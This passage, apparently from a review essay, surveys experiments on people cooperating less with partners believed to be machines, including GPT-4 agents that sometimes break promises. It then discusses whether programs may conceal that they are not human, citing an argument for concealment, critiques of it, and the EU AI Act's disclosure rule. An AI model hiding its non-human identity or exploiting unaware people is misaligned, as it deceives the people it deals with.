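If human-like play were enough for people to accept a partner, they should cooperate as much with humans they wrongly believe to be machines as with humans they know to be human. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,988 Americans. All the players were human, so any drop in cooperation with supposed machines had to come from what people believed about their partners.

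Participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to every member of the group, including the contributor. Some groups knew that all their members were people. In others, every member read that the other three were computer programs.

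| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty, in tokens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and they saw only the group total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Nothing, but they saw each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward other players | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish other players | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish other players | −1.5 to 2.3 |

A reward cost 4 tokens and gave the recipient 12, while a punishment cost 4 and took away 12. Either one alone raised contributions in both kinds of group, so the penalty remained, and it disappeared only when both were available.

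Part of this result may come from less cooperation among people who knew they were playing people. Compared with having one tool, having both raised contributions by 1.8 tokens in groups that believed their partners were machines (*p* = 0.025) and lowered them by 1.0 in groups that knew their partners were people. The decrease could be chance (*p* = 0.17), but it accounts for about a third of the narrowing of the gap between the two kinds of groups.

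The mechanism probably involves rewards more than punishments, which players used at only 2% to 4% of opportunities. When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were machines often cut their contribution after receiving two or three rewards, as if to find out whether they could get the same rewards for contributing less. They stopped doing this when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues did not design the experiment to test for this pattern and noticed it only afterward.

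The penalty might be smaller for one person playing with three machines that contributed as people normally do. Here, all four members of a "machine" group held the same false belief, so each was responding to three others who were also holding back. Even so, these partners faced the penalty although their play was really human, which is strong evidence against the last step in Jung and Hoey's argument.

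### Fair agents and broken promises

A machine might still overcome the penalty by playing or communicating better than people. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before choosing, the partners sent each other two messages. Some students played with people, and others with GPT-4 in one of three roles. The selfish agent pursued its own score, the cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and the fair agent balanced both players' interests with a slight preference for its own. None of the agents had instructions on when to cooperate or keep a promise.

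Students who knew that their partner was an "intelligent machine" cooperated with the fair agent about as much as students did with each other (*p* = 0.3). They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent and about one standard deviation less with the selfish one. The fair agent had usually cooperated, but like the human players, it sometimes broke a promise to do so. When it broke a promise, it mostly cited the risk of a bad or unequal result in its written reasoning.

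The researchers suggest that occasional broken promises made the fair agent seem more like a person. Of the three agents, people cooperated most with those that sometimes broke their promises. This doesn't show that broken promises caused more cooperation, because the agents also differed in what they wrote and how often they defected. The cooperative agent may have done badly simply because it always cooperated, so students could exploit it without consequences. S# had worked well by keeping its promises, but it also punished partners who defected.

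Some of the penalty remained even with the fair agent. Students reached agreements to cooperate with it more often than with other students, but they also broke those agreements more often. The additional agreements roughly offset the additional breaches, so students cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with each other.

In a second version, students read only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The main results were the same, so the explicit label seems to have mattered little in this experiment. The participants were mostly Chinese university students, and the earlier comparison of Japan and the United States suggests that the size of a machine penalty varies by country.

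### When only one player in four is a machine

*Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no machine penalty. In its public goods game, 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. Half the groups were told that the fourth player was human, and half that it was an AI. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average contribution in the previous round.

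Average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever description people had read. The researchers calculate that a difference of more than about 4 tokens between the descriptions is unlikely. They conclude that people follow the group's behaviour regardless of its members' identity.

The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. People's contributions did follow the group's earlier contributions, but they differed little between groups where the bot gave everything and groups where it gave nothing, even though this changed the group's total by 100 tokens every round. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because people in the same group influence each other and each of the six conditions had only about 13 groups.

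The results are compatible with those of Makovi and colleagues, who also ran some groups in which only one or two of the other three players were supposedly machines. These groups contributed as much as groups that believed everyone was human. When one player in four is a machine, two thirds of the benefit a contribution gives others still goes to people, compared with none when all three partners are machines. Mutzner and colleagues also showed players only the group's total, so nobody could single out the AI. Their finding probably applies more to large or anonymous groups than to one person playing with one machine.

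### What honesty costs

If a program gets better results only while people take it for a person, an honest developer has to give up those results. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that people might reasonably accept some concealment in exchange for smoother cooperation. They compare it to orchestra auditions held behind a screen so the jury can't see who is playing. Asking permission each time would reveal the program, so people would have to agree in advance on a general policy about when programs may hide that they aren't human.

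The researchers themselves point out that the comparison is weak because the screen protects musicians from unfair treatment, whereas nobody owes a machine fairness. Concealing the machine therefore has only efficiency in its favour, and it may conflict with respect for the people it deceives. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist who commented on the study for Nature Middle East (2019), hopes that "we default to a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that human contact has benefits that are hard to measure and easy for developers to overlook when they pursue efficiency.

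Concealment would also help programs that treat people badly. S++ exploits weaker opponents when it can, and a person who doesn't know what they are facing is less able to guard against this. The benefit of concealment might not last, because two thirds of Ferraz and Houf's participants who had faced a person thought they had faced an AI. If people come to suspect that any stranger online is a machine, programs will gain less by passing for human, and real people will start to face the penalty for being thought a machine.

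The effect of telling people the truth about their opponent depends on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. In the all-pay auction, mentioning an optimising machine lowered the price by 8.8 points. That saves bidders money at the expense of whoever collects the bids, but the mention also reduced the chance that both players finished ahead by 4.6 percentage points. Combining rewards with punishments, or using an agent that negotiates well and acts fairly, may recover some of the lost cooperation without deceiving anyone.

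European law will generally require companies to tell people when an opponent is an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk systems, but left this date unchanged.

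The Act makes an exception where it is obvious that the system is an AI. Ferraz and Houf argue that a description can still matter in such cases, because their participants usually recognised the agents and the wording affected prices anyway. The Act does not prescribe the wording, so a company whose software bids against people could call it "an AI", "an AI trained to imitate humans" or "an AI trained to play optimally", as long as the description is true. In this auction, only the last description detectably changed how people bid.
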